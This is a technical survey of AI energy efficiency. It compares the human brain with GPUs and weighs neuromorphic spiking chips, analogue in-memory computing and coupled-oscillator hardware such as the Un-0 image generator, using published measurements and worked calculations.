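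*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours of energy in May 2025. This includes cooling and machines kept idle in case of a surge, but not training. It equals 864 joules, or about as much energy as the brain uses in 43 seconds.

In 43 seconds, a person can say about 140 words or answer several easy questions, but few people could write 140 good words. Someone who spends 20 minutes drafting a letter uses 6.7 watt-hours of brain energy, 28 times as much as the median prompt. Answering a question in five seconds would use about a ninth as much energy as the prompt. Google did not match its prompts to human tasks, so 43 seconds is best treated as a break-even point.

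The break-even point also varies widely. If Google counts only the active AI chips, it gets 0.10 watt-hours per prompt, or 18 seconds of brain power. Peters (2025) mentions an outside estimate of up to 40 watt-hours per prompt for OpenAI's GPT-5, or two hours. According to Elsworth and colleagues, the median Gemini prompt used 33 times as much energy a year earlier, which would be about 24 minutes. Google achieved most of this reduction by making its models and software more efficient, without a new kind of computer.

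Competition mathematics allows a more closely matched comparison. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) gives contestants three hours for 15 problems, during which a brain uses 60 watt-hours. If a contestant gets 12 right, or 80%, their brain uses 5 watt-hours per correct answer. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) reports the GPU energy used by models that anyone can download. Those that scored above 80% on AIME problems used between 1.5 and 50 watt-hours per correct answer, depending on the model and the hardware. That ranges from less than a third of the energy the contestant's brain used to ten times as much.

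Yang and Armour ran their GPUs at full capacity and counted only the GPUs' energy. They note that Google's total is about 1.7 times the energy used by its active chips. Applying that ratio would raise their range to between 2.6 and 85 watt-hours. Energy use can be higher under other conditions. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports 87 watt-hours per AIME problem, whether or not the answer is correct, for a model on Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs, including processors and memory. Still, a well-chosen model and a very good student seem to use roughly the same energy on this task, excluding the energy used to train either of them.

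The student's brain would have been running anyway, so one could count only the extra energy used for the exam. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports an analysis in which a brain on an active task used only 5% more energy than a resting one. The exam would then take about 3 extra watt-hours, or 0.25 per correct answer, making the student more efficient than every model. This is the right way to count for someone deciding whether to do a sum or ask a chatbot. It does not help an engineer much, because a machine built like a brain would presumably need resting power too.

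Altman thinks AI has "probably" caught up with people in energy efficiency if models are compared after training, according to Fortune (2026). For written work, he may well be right. *The Carbon Emissions of Writing and Illustrating are Lower for AI* reports that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less greenhouse gas per page than a human writer. But carbon totals depend heavily on how much of the writer's life is counted, and a chip designer can learn little about the brain from them.

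### How many operations does the brain perform?

Another approach is to compare operations per joule, as chip designers do, but nobody has a reliable figure for the brain's operations. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) instead asked how many additions and multiplications per second would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods.

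The method he trusts most is to estimate how much computation it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail. By Olin-Ammentorp's figures, the brain has 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses and its neurons fire about 0.7 times a second on average, so between 7 × 10¹³ and 7 × 10¹⁴ signals cross synapses every second. If one operation is enough to represent each signal, the model needs that many operations per second. But a neuron's branches may process their inputs in complicated ways, and each signal might then need 100 operations. Much of the activity might also be irrelevant to thought, which would lower the figure. Nobody knows how much of this detail matters, so the estimates differ by orders of magnitude.

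Carlsmith finds anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second plausible. He also considers scaling up from a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, such as the retina, but gives this less weight because the rest of the brain may work differently. Overall, he thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and he puts the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed below 10%. Higher claims are common. IFLScience quotes a researcher at the US standards institute NIST who says the brain performs 10¹⁸ operations per second, a thousand times Carlsmith's 10¹⁵.

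The table divides each estimate by 20 watts and compares the result with the H100's 5.65 trillion operations per joule.

| Operations per second | Operations per joule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 0.5 trillion | H100 about 11 times better |
| 10¹⁵ | 50 trillion | Brain about 9 times better |
| 10¹⁷ | 5,000 trillion | Brain about 900 times better |
| 10¹⁸ | 50,000 trillion | Brain about 9,000 times better |

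So the brain is a thousand times more efficient only if we use a figure at or above the top of Carlsmith's range. The H100's rating is a peak that real programs rarely reach, which would favour the brain somewhat. The larger problem is that Carlsmith's figures are for a computer that could match the brain, and the brain may not perform anything like these operations. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) reports the physicist's view that we are "basically clueless" about how the brain's computation works.

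Before the current boom, comparisons often estimated that a computer would need gigawatts to match the brain. In 2006, Zimmer's *You're a Dim Bulb* reported the Stanford engineer Kwabena Boahen's claim that the brain handles 10¹⁶ synaptic events a second on 10 watts, and that an equally powerful computer would need a gigawatt. At the H100's peak efficiency, 10¹⁶ simple operations a second now take less than 2 kilowatts. *AHaH Computing* estimates that simulating a human-scale cortex in real time would take more than 7 gigawatts, but a computer can do some of what a person does, such as long division, without simulating neurons.

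### The Landauer limit

Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, which lowers the memory's entropy, so the second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to absorb heat. The minimum heat is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this Landauer limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so the brain's 20 watts is enough to erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Carlsmith uses this kind of calculation to set a rough upper limit on how much computation the brain could be doing.

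Today's chips use far more energy than the physical minimum. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, roughly 7 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. Fetching the two numbers from memory can take about 65,000 times as much energy as adding them.

The Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. It does not show that enormous savings are achievable, because it gives no reason to think that anyone can build a machine that operates close to it. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* treats tens of *kT* per bit as ambitious but realistic for future electronics, and notes that the limit does not apply to reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits. The limit also does not determine how many bits a machine must erase to perform a task. It is the same for a neuron, an oscillator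 and a GPU at the same temperature, so it favours no particular design.

Researchers disagree widely about how close the brain comes to the Landauer limit. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* puts the limit for the brain at 2.37 watts and its actual power for computing and communication at about 3 watts, which would make it 79% efficient. But at 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, 2.37 watts means about 9 billion erasures per neuron every second, which is hard to believe of a cell that fires less than once a second on average. *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* finds that neurons compute about 100 million times less efficiently than an ideal device. According to *Brain activity and cognition*, one bit of visual information in blowflies takes about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, or 17 million times the limit. If these lower estimates of efficiency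 are right, the brain is far from the limit and a machine might one day be more efficient.

The cortex study also complicates the usual explanation for the brain's low power use, which is that signalling is sparse and synapses double as memory. The study attributes only 0.1 watts to computation in the cortex and 3.5 watts to long-distance communication. The brain avoids moving its weights, but it still has to move signals, which takes 35 times as much power as the computing. It does seem to move them efficiently. The memory fetch described above uses about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules per bit, 400 times as much as the blowfly uses, though the two tasks are not really equivalent.

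### Could silicon do the same?

The brain's methods may not suit a chip. Neurons can fire at most about a thousand times a second, while digital circuits switch billions of times a second. The brain makes up for its slowness with 86 billion neurons working in parallel, so a chip that ran at the same pace would need far more circuitry to match the output of a conventional one. Cells grow by themselves, but silicon is expensive, and Olin-Ammentorp points out that chip owners need high throughput to justify the cost. Whether the energy savings would cover the cost of the extra silicon depends partly on the price of electricity.

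The brain's tolerance of noise is easier to copy. Synapses seem to store their strengths with less than 5 bits of precision, and AI developers already compress some models' weights to 4 bits. Yang and Armour found that going from 16-bit to 8-bit weights cut GPU energy use by about a quarter with almost no change in scores. Because this works on ordinary GPUs, it also reduces the efficiency advantage that a brain-inspired chip could offer.

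Defenders of the 20-watt argument can fairly reply that no law of physics prevents non-biological hardware from matching the brain's efficiency. The Landauer limit supports them, since it is far below the energy that either brains or chips use per operation. But investors need that efficiency to be achieved within the life of a fund. Meanwhile, ordinary chips are still improving, though more slowly than the historical trend. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the gain in the energy efficiency of AI hardware at roughly 40% a year.

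## Do spiking chips use less energy than ordinary chips on the same task?

Spiking chips often use less energy than ordinary chips when inputs arrive one at a time and most of the network is inactive, as in an acoustic sensor that detects faults in a machine. When a chip handles many requests at once, as in a data centre, the advantage shrinks and sometimes reverses. The size of a published saving depends heavily on which ordinary chip the researchers used for comparison and which parts of each system they measured.

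### How a spiking neuron works

A spiking neuron keeps a running total, the membrane potential, named after the voltage across a real neuron's membrane. Incoming spikes add to the total, and a fixed fraction leaks away at each time step. If the total reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and resets by subtracting the threshold. *Towards Memory- and Time-Efficient Backpropagation for Training Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) gives the usual rule, which in slightly simplified notation is

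*u*[*t*] = *λ*(*u*[*t* − 1] − *θs*[*t* − 1]) + (weights of the inputs that spike at *t*)

Here *u* is the potential, *θ* is the threshold, *λ* is the fraction of the potential left after the leak, and *s* is 1 if the neuron fired and 0 if it did not.

Suppose the threshold is 1, the neuron keeps 80% of its potential at each step, and one input with a weight of 0.5 spikes at every step. The potential goes from 0.5 to 0.9 to 1.22, and the neuron fires. The reset subtracts the threshold, leaving 0.22, and after the leak and the next input the potential is 0.676. If the weight were 0.15, the potential would level off at 0.75, where the leak cancels the input, and the neuron would never fire.

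A spiking chip can save energy in two ways. First, a spike is either present or absent, so the chip doesn't have to multiply it by a weight. It just adds the weight when there is a spike. Second, the chip can keep each neuron's weights and potential in memory beside the circuit that uses them. Intel's Loihi 2, a research chip, has 120 cores, each with its own memory and room for up to 8,192 neurons. BrainChip's Akida AKD1000 has 80 processing units that compute and read memory only when a spike arrives, according to *Benchmarking the Energy Cost of Assurance in Neuromorphic Edge Robotics* (2026).

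Neurons that don't fire still use some energy. The energy model in *SpikeQ* (2026) includes the energy each neuron uses to update its potential and check it against the threshold at every time step, whether or not the neuron fires.

### Training with surrogate gradients

The threshold makes spiking networks hard to train with backpropagation, which uses the slope of each neuron's output, or how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. A spiking neuron outputs 0 below the threshold and 1 above it, so the slope is infinite at the threshold and zero everywhere else. Backpropagation multiplies slopes together, so a single zero makes the whole product zero and the earlier weights aren't updated.

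Surrogate gradients get round this by changing only the backward pass. The neuron still either fires or doesn't on the forward pass, but on the backward pass the training program replaces the step with a smooth curve, such as an S-shaped sigmoid centred on the threshold, and uses that curve's slope. For a neuron with a potential of 0.9 and a threshold of 1, the true slope is 0, but the standard sigmoid gives about 0.25. Training can then adjust the weights that brought the neuron close to firing. A weight still needs a spike to pass through it before it can change, as *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning* (2021) points out, so a network whose neurons fire too rarely may not learn.

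Some other methods use the timing of spikes, which has an ordinary gradient, but *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks* (2024) notes that these methods need extra mechanisms to create or remove spikes.

Most engineers train spiking networks on GPUs, using surrogate gradients to make backpropagation possible, so any energy the spiking chip saves is saved at inference. *Event-based backpropagation on the neuromorphic platform SpiNNaker2* (2024) describes an exception, in which the training ran on the spiking chip itself. A training step took 61 milliseconds at 0.45 watts, compared with 6.6 milliseconds at 13.5 watts on an Nvidia RTX 4070 GPU. SpiNNaker2 used 31% of the GPU's energy but took nine times as long. The GPU drew far less than its rated 200 watts, so the job was probably too small to use it efficiently.

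### When does a spike use less energy than a multiplication?

The usual argument for spiking networks is based only on the energy used for arithmetic. In an ordinary network, a layer with *N* connections does one multiply-add per connection, so it uses *N* × *E*(multiply-add). A spiking network does one addition each time a spike crosses a connection, so the same layer uses *N* × *s* × *E*(add), where *s* is the mean number of spikes per connection over the whole run. If the network runs for four time steps and a tenth of the inputs spike at each step, *s* is 0.4.

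*Brain-Inspired Multimodal Spiking Neural Network for Image-Text Retrieval* (2026) uses the standard energy figures for an old generation of chips, 4.6 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for a 32-bit multiply-add and 0.9 for an addition. At these values, the spiking layer uses 0.36 picojoules per connection, almost 13 times less than the ordinary layer. It would use more energy than the ordinary layer only if it averaged more than about 5.1 spikes per connection (4.6/0.9).

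But an engineer trying to save energy would run the ordinary network at lower precision than 32 bits. *SpikeAD* (2026), which describes a spiking network for spotting small objects in images, puts an 8-bit multiply-add at 0.3 picojoules and an integer addition at 0.1. The break-even *s* falls to 3, and the saving at an *s* of 0.4 falls to 7.5-fold. If the spiking network kept its 32-bit additions, it would use 0.36 picojoules, more than the 8-bit network's 0.3. The saving also depends on which ordinary network is used for comparison. By its designers' calculations, SpikeAD uses one-eleventh of the energy of the same network with 8-bit multiply-adds, but about a third of the energy of separately designed ordinary detectors with roughly similar accuracy.

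These calculations also leave out the energy used to move data. Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024) include it in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*. They assume that sending a spike to a neighbouring core takes 3 picojoules, based on figures for Intel's first Loihi chip. That is about 55 times the energy of an addition on a fairly modern chip, which takes about 0.054 picojoules. Most of the energy for sending a spike goes to addressing and routing, because spikes arrive at unpredictable times and places. An ordinary network can send its values in a fixed order, which takes about 0.25 picojoules per bit.

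Yan and colleagues also choose an ordinary network whose units can carry the same information as the spiking neurons. Over *T* time steps, a spiking neuron can fire anywhere from 0 to *T* times, so its spike count has *T* + 1 possible values. An ordinary unit can carry the same information in log₂(*T* + 1) bits, rounded up. For four time steps this is 3 bits, which take 0.75 picojoules to send, compared with 1.2 picojoules for the spikes at an *s* of 0.4.

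| What the calculation counts | Ordinary network (pJ per connection) | Spiking network at *s* = 0.4 (pJ per connection) | Break-even *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit arithmetic | 4.6 | 0.36 | 5.1 |
| 8-bit arithmetic, integer additions | 0.3 | 0.04 | 3 |
| Sending values between cores | 0.75 | 1.2 | 0.25 |

A 13-fold saving can become a 60% loss even if the neurons fire just as often. Yan and colleagues' full model, which adds arithmetic, weight reads and neuron updates, gives a similar result. For five time steps, the spiking network uses less energy only if fewer than 5.7% of its inputs spike at each step, which is an *s* of about 0.29. Raising or lowering the assumed transfer energies by half moves this limit to between 3.4% and 10.8%.

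They then trained matched pairs of image-recognition networks, recorded how often the neurons fired, and put the results into the energy model. With three time steps, the spiking network used 1% less energy than its twin on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, but both got only about 82% of the pictures right. With five steps, accuracy rose to about 92%, but the spiking network used 41% more energy than its twin. A spiking version of Meta's language model Llama-2 7B, with 15 time steps, would use 3.8 times as much energy as its twin. All of these energy figures were calculated, not measured on a chip.

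Defenders of spiking can reply that the result depends on the high energy needed to deliver a spike, which better hardware could lower. Yan and colleagues' figures support this. If sending a spike took no more energy per bit than sending ordinary data, the spiking network would use less energy in all 12 of their main image comparisons instead of one. Some newer designs cut this overhead. *Spike-Aware Gradient-Based Mixed-Precision Quantization of Spiking Neural Networks for Vision Applications* (2026) simulates one, LoAS, against an ordinary accelerator with the same kind of processing element, and finds that the spiking network uses 2.6 to 4.5 times less energy. Sending fewer spikes would also help. With a code that allows each neuron at most one spike, Yan and colleagues' spiking networks use less energy in seven of the 12 comparisons.

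The task also makes a large difference. *NeuroBench* (Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues, 2023), which presents a set of shared tests for brain-inspired algorithms and chips, reports operation counts for networks that recognise spoken words. For each one-second clip, the spiking network needed 73 million additions and the ordinary one 7.9 million multiply-adds. Even with the 32-bit energy figures, which favour spiking, the spiking network would use 1.8 times as much energy, and it was less accurate. When the task was to predict a monkey's movements from its brain activity, the spiking network needed only 276 additions per prediction, while the ordinary one needed 3,836 multiply-adds for the same accuracy. That would cut the energy used for arithmetic by a factor of 71. The second task suits a spiking network unusually well because signals from a brain are already sparse spikes.

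### Small sensors

Tests on physical chips usually show energy savings, some very large. The table compares some of the best-known or most recent results with their baselines.

| Chip | Task | Reported saving | Baseline | Main gap in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynSense Xylo | Classifying background sound | 33-fold | Arduino microcontroller board | Counts Xylo's chip but not its board |
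| Intel Loihi 2 | Detecting faulty machines by sound | 126-fold | Nvidia V100S GPU | Ignores standby power |
| Intel Loihi 2 | Generating text | About 2-fold | Nvidia Jetson, a small GPU computer | The Jetson ran a better model |
| SpiNNaker2 | Language modelling | 18-fold | A GPU with one request at a time | No batching |
| IBM NorthPole (does not spike) | Generating text | 73-fold | Nvidia H100 with one request at a time | No batching on the GPU |

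The best evidence for spiking chips in small devices is probably NeuroBench's test of Xylo, a tiny chip with about 1,000 neurons. The test compared Xylo with an Arduino running an ordinary network. Both classified one-second recordings as coming from an airport, a street, a bus or a park. Xylo was right 79.9% of the time and the Arduino 79.6%. Xylo used 0.028 millijoules per clip above its idle energy, compared with 0.934 for the Arduino.

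Yik and colleagues measured the whole Arduino board but only the Xylo chip, and subtracting idle energy removes only some of this unfairness. They also compared a specialised chip with a general-purpose microcontroller. A chip specialised for ordinary networks would have been a harder test, and it is the alternative an earbud maker would consider buying. In *Neuromorphic Energy-Aware Learning for Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation* (2026), Xylo used 28 times less energy per decision than an ordinary network on a Jetson, but that figure also compares the Xylo core with the Jetson's full system.

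Buyers have less evidence about the energy use of the other products. BrainChip's statement that Akida runs on milliwatts doesn't include how much work the chip does at that power or a comparison with another chip. NeuroBench's first hardware results cover neither Akida nor the T1, a processor sold by the Dutch company Innatera, although Innatera's staff helped design the benchmark, along with people from Intel, SynSense and SpiNNcloud.

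Standby power can cancel much of a saving. *Low-Power, Neuromorphic, Acoustic Anomaly Detection for Persistent Machine Monitoring* (2026) reports the 126-fold figure for a system of 16 Loihi 2 chips, but that figure covers only dynamic energy, which is what a chip uses above its idle level. The Loihi 2 system used 0.043 millijoules of dynamic energy per sound sample and the GPU used 5.35. The 16 chips also draw about 16 watts when idle. With idle power included, the Loihi 2 system used roughly 4.6 millijoules per sample and the GPU 9.5, a twofold saving. Much of the delay in processing each sample came from sending data to the chips over Ethernet. With the inputs already loaded, the saving in total energy was about 12-fold.

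The first Loihi had the same problem on a smaller scale. *Full Feature Spiking Neural Network Simulation on Micro-Controllers for Neuromorphic Applications* (2026) cites 23.6 picojoules per spike for the chip and about 1 watt of overhead for the surrounding system. The chip would have to process 42 billion spikes a second before the spikes used as much energy as the overhead. For SpiNNaker2, *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) finds a clear advantage while the chip is computing, but exchanging data with the chip took 10 to 100 times as much energy as exchanging data with an ordinary processor or GPU. These overheads matter most in research systems. A commercial sensor could avoid many of them by putting the microphone or camera next to the chip, as SynSense does.

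Some savings come with worse results. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Robot Control with Intel's Loihi 2 Neuromorphic Hardware* (2025) reports that a robot controller on Loihi 2 used 12% of the dynamic energy it used on a GPU, but strayed about 8 centimetres further from its intended position on random manoeuvres. In NeuroBench's optimisation test, where the chip searches for the best of many possible solutions, Loihi 2 used 37 times less power than a desktop processor. It did well under tight deadlines, but the desktop processor found better solutions when given ten seconds or more.

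Ordinary chips can also save energy by skipping zeros, as spiking chips do. *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions* (2026) adds instructions for this to otherwise conventional processor cores. On one layer of a spiking image network, the modified cores used 2.4 to 4.4 times less energy than the best neuromorphic processor in the comparison. If this holds more widely, a company could sell chips with these energy savings without building a spiking chip.

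### Data centres

Data centres process requests in batches, which weakens both of the spiking chip's advantages. Batching already spreads the energy of loading each weight over many users, so keeping the weight beside the computation saves much less. The system can also skip fewer weights, because it needs an input's weights if that input spikes for any user in the batch. If each input has a 10% chance of spiking for a given user, independently of the other users, the chance that it stays silent for everyone in a batch of 64 is 0.9⁶⁴, or about one in 850, so the system needs nearly every weight.

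SpiNNaker2 can use more or less energy than a GPU depending on how many inputs they process at once. *Language Modeling on a SpiNNaker 2 Neuromorphic Chip* (2023) compares the chip with Nvidia's A100 GPU on recognising hand gestures at the same accuracy. With one gesture at a time, SpiNNaker2 used 0.023 joules and the GPU used 0.067. With six at a time, SpiNNaker2 still used 0.023 joules per gesture, but the GPU used only 0.011. The GPU was much faster in both cases.

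*The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026) reports the 18-fold saving on a language model, again with one input at a time. In its tests of individual operations, SpiNNaker2 used 21 times less energy than a GPU on one fully connected layer, but about four times more on the larger of two matrix multiplications. Matrix multiplication dominates large language models, so the second result is a poor sign for serving them on SpiNNaker2.

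Running a spiking model on a data centre's existing GPUs would not save energy either. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) compares a spiking language model with a similarly sized version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on the same GPU. The spiking model used roughly three times as much energy per token, mainly because it was four times slower.

In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran a language model on a spiking chip, though the model does not strictly spike. Its units send whole numbers to one another, and nearly all its weights are −1, 0 or 1 times a shared scale, so the chip can replace matrix multiplication with additions. The model has 370 million parameters in 24 blocks. The researchers tested one block on one chip and estimated from this that the full model would use 59 millijoules per token. When they put all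 24 blocks on 24 chips, they measured 405 millijoules per token, almost seven times the estimate. They expect further work to bring the figure down towards the estimate.

Loihi 2 still used less energy, at 405 millijoules per token, than the Jetson, which used between about 720 and 1,200 with two transformers of 400 and 500 million parameters. The advantage grew with longer texts, because the Loihi 2 model's energy per token does not depend on length. But this was not a matched comparison. The larger transformer averaged 51% on six language tests, while the Loihi 2 model averaged about 40% in a GPU simulation. The transformers also ran at 16 bits, and fewer bits would probably have reduced their energy use. The Loihi 2 figure also leaves out the model's first and last layers, which would need about seven more chips.

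Abreu and colleagues also ran the same model on an H100, which gives a better comparison of the hardware. When generating text for one user, the H100 used about 10 joules per token, roughly 24 times as much as Loihi 2. The H100 was more efficient when reading a 16,000-token prompt because it could process the tokens in parallel. It used 0.9 millijoules per token, about a quarter of Loihi 2's 3.7.

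IBM's NorthPole is the most serious attempt to bring a brain-inspired chip into the data centre. It doesn't use spikes and relies instead on where its memory is placed. Each chip has 192 megabytes of memory spread among 256 cores, and the model's weights stay there while the model runs. The Next Platform reported that in an early image test, NorthPole processed 25 times as many images per joule as Nvidia's V100, a GPU made with a similar manufacturing process.

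NorthPole's energy advantage over GPUs on language models depends on the GPU's batch size, the number of users it serves at once. In *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*, Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues (2024) ran a 3-billion-parameter model on 16 NorthPole cards, which produced 42 tokens per joule while serving 28 users. An H100 serving one user produced 0.58, giving NorthPole a 73-fold advantage. But Nvidia's smaller L4 produced 19 when serving 64 users, and NorthPole's advantage over it was only 2.2-fold. The researchers measured NorthPole's power but assumed that each GPU drew the same power at every batch size, so the 73-fold figure is probably too high.

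NorthPole was fast as well as efficient, even though the chips it was compared with were made with much newer processes. Each user got a new token about every millisecond, compared with every 46 milliseconds on the L4. A GPU can be fast or energy-efficient, depending on the batch size, but it is hard to get both at once. Having both could matter for AI agents, which may have to generate thousands of tokens before they finish a task.

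The saving seems smaller for a complete system. In *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025) measured 10 kilowatts for six servers running an 8-billion-parameter model, or about 1 joule per token, but gave no GPU baseline. In the earlier test, an H100 serving 16 users needed about 0.2 joules per token for the 3-billion-parameter model. Scaling this up for the larger model and adding Epoch AI's allowance for servers and cooling gives about 1.4 joules per token. This crude estimate suggests that NorthPole uses only slightly less energy than a moderately busy H100, and the H100 might use less than NorthPole with a larger batch.

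NorthPole's small memory also limits the size of the models it can run. The 8-billion-parameter model needs 84 cards, and DeBole and colleagues calculate that one with 120 billion parameters would need 440 cards in two racks. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model would need more than 3,600 cards. The researchers recommend NorthPole mainly for the small and medium-sized models that businesses use for particular jobs.

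## Can analogue and oscillator chips run AI on a thousandth of the power?

Nobody seems to have built an analogue or oscillator chip that runs a useful AI task on a thousandth of the power. Calculations suggest that an analogue circuit could do its part of the work on a thousandth of the energy a GPU uses, or less. But the ordinary electronics around it would then account for nearly all of the system's energy use, so the overall saving could be closer to tenfold.

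### Multiplying with resistors

An analogue chip can multiply and add using resistors and wires instead of arithmetic circuits. By Ohm's law, the current through a resistor is the voltage across it times its conductance, which is how easily it lets current through. If the voltage represents an input and the conductance represents a weight, the current represents their product. Currents that flow into the same wire add up, so the wire carries the sum of the products. Suppose inputs of 0.2 and 0.1 volts are applied to resistors with conductances of 3 and 5 microsiemens, respectively. The currents are 0.6 and 0.5 microamps, so the shared wire carries 1.1 microamps, which represents the weighted sum that a unit in a neural network computes.

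A grid of these resistors, called a crossbar, multiplies a whole matrix at once. The inputs arrive along the rows, and each column adds up its currents. For negative weights, the chip subtracts one column's current from another's. The resistors also store the weights, so the weights never have to move to a processor. Engineers call this analogue in-memory computing.

The rest of the computer is digital, so some of the energy saved is spent on conversion. The chip has to turn each input number into a voltage and each column's current back into a number. A grid of 256 by 256 resistors does 65,536 multiplications with 512 conversions, or 128 multiplications per conversion. A bigger grid would improve that ratio, but each column would have more possible totals, and telling them apart would take a more precise converter, which uses more energy. A deep network usually needs a new round of conversions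 at every layer.

*Conditional Dynamical Systems for Image Generation* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from two in-memory chips. One uses resistive memory and performs about 30 trillion operations per joule with 4-bit inputs and 5-bit weights. The other uses a modified form of the memory found in ordinary processors and reaches 37.5 trillion, but with 2-bit inputs. These figures are five to seven times the H100's 5.65 trillion, far short of a thousandfold saving. The H100's rating is for more precise 8-bit numbers and covers the whole chip, so a fairer comparison would narrow the gap. However, the in-memory chips were made with a much older manufacturing process, and a newer one would probably improve their efficiency.

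### Computing with coupled oscillators

Unconventional AI wants to replace most of the multiplication instead of doing it with less power. Its proposed chips would contain thousands of oscillators, circuits whose voltage rises and falls in a regular cycle. An oscillator's phase is its position in that cycle, measured as an angle. When two oscillators are connected, each speeds up or slows down in response to the other.

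The usual description is the Kuramoto model, which the physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto introduced in 1975:

d*θ*ᵢ/d*t* = *ω*ᵢ + Σⱼ *K*ᵢⱼ sin(*θ*ⱼ − *θ*ᵢ)

Here *θ*ᵢ is the phase of oscillator *i*, *ω*ᵢ is its natural frequency (the speed at which it would run alone), and *K*ᵢⱼ is how strongly oscillator *j* pulls on it. The sine makes the pull vanish when the two are in step.

Two oscillators have natural frequencies of 10 and 11 radians per second and pull on each other with a strength of 1. If *φ* is the faster one's lead, subtracting one equation from the other gives d*φ*/d*t* = 1 − 2 sin *φ*. They start in step, and the lead begins to grow at 1 radian per second. As it grows, the coupling slows the faster oscillator and speeds up the slower one. At a lead of 30 degrees, sin *φ* is 0.5, so the lead stops growing and both oscillators run at 10.5 radians per second. With a strength of only 0.4,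 the right-hand side becomes 1 − 0.8 sin *φ*, which is always positive, so the two never lock together.

A negative coupling pushes oscillators apart. Two identical ones settle at opposite points of the cycle. Three that all repel one another can't all be opposite, so they settle a third of a cycle apart. In a network of thousands, the final phases depend on all the couplings in a very complicated way, and the circuit reaches them without calculating any sines. If the oscillators have equal natural frequencies and each pair pulls equally in both directions, the network always moves towards lower values of an energy function, like a ball rolling downhill. To make the network compute something, engineers have to find couplings that lead it to useful patterns.

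### How Un-0 makes a picture

Un-0, which Unconventional AI released in June 2026, is the company's first attempt at this. Its oscillators start at random phases, and different starting phases produce different pictures. A smaller group of oscillators acts as the prompt. Its phases represent a class of image, such as shoes or trains, and it pulls the main group towards patterns in that class. According to Sun and colleagues, the main group does not affect the smaller one, and the strengths of the connections between them depend on the class.

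After a fixed time, the program records the phases of the main group. A decoder, a conventional neural network, turns them into pixel colours. Sun and colleagues count 19.4 million parameters in the version with 4,096 oscillators, including 2.3 million in the decoder. Nearly all of the other 17.1 million are probably coupling strengths, since a separate one in each direction for every pair of oscillators would make about 16.8 million.

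Training set the couplings and the natural frequencies, as Deutscher reported. *Generative Models on Analog Hardware with Dynamics* (Wang, 2026) explains how to train such a system. Sara Achour, a co-founder of Unconventional AI, is a co-author. A program simulates the oscillators from start to finish, a second network scores how realistic the result looks, and backpropagation uses that score to adjust the couplings, working back through every step of the simulation.

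Wang found that it was important to score only the final state during training. Developers often train conventional image generators to follow a prescribed path from noise to picture. An ordinary network is flexible enough to do this, but oscillators can only move as their physics allows. When Wang tried to make simulated oscillators follow straight paths, they scattered and missed the target. When Wang scored only the endpoint, they reached it by first drifting towards an average picture and then separating into distinct ones.

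Before Un-0, *Kuramoto Orientation Diffusion Models* (Song, Keller and colleagues, 2025) used these Kuramoto equations in a diffusion model, a type of image generator that turns noise into a picture step by step. That system was designed for ordinary computers, though, and still relied on a neural network to guide the steps.

### How good are the pictures?

The standard measure of quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). An image-recognition network reduces each picture to a list of features, and the FID compares the features of generated pictures with those of real ones. With only one feature, the FID would be the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If real pictures had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and generated ones had a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, the FID would be 1 + 1 = 2. Lower scores are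 better, and scores on different sets of pictures are not comparable.

| Generator | Pictures | Oscillators | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Un-0 | CIFAR-10, 32×32 pixels | 1,024 | 11.01 |
| Un-0 | CIFAR-10, 32×32 pixels | 4,096 | 8.76 |
| Kuramoto model by Sun and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 32×32 pixels | 4,096 | 5.37 |
| Un-0 | ImageNet, 64×64 pixels | 6,656 | 8.41 |
| Un-0 | ImageNet, 64×64 pixels | 16,384 | 6.74 |

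The Un-0 scores come from the company and were reported by Live Science. For the second row, Sun and colleagues give 8.86 instead of 8.76, probably because they use a variant of the FID that standardises how images are resized.

The best conventional generators score about 1.4 to 1.5 on CIFAR-10, according to Wizwand's *Unconditional Image Generation* leaderboard. Un-0 matches early generators such as Google's BigGAN and OpenAI's iDDPM, according to Live Science, which date from 2018 and 2021. The company also concedes that conventional generators produce better images for the same number of parameters.

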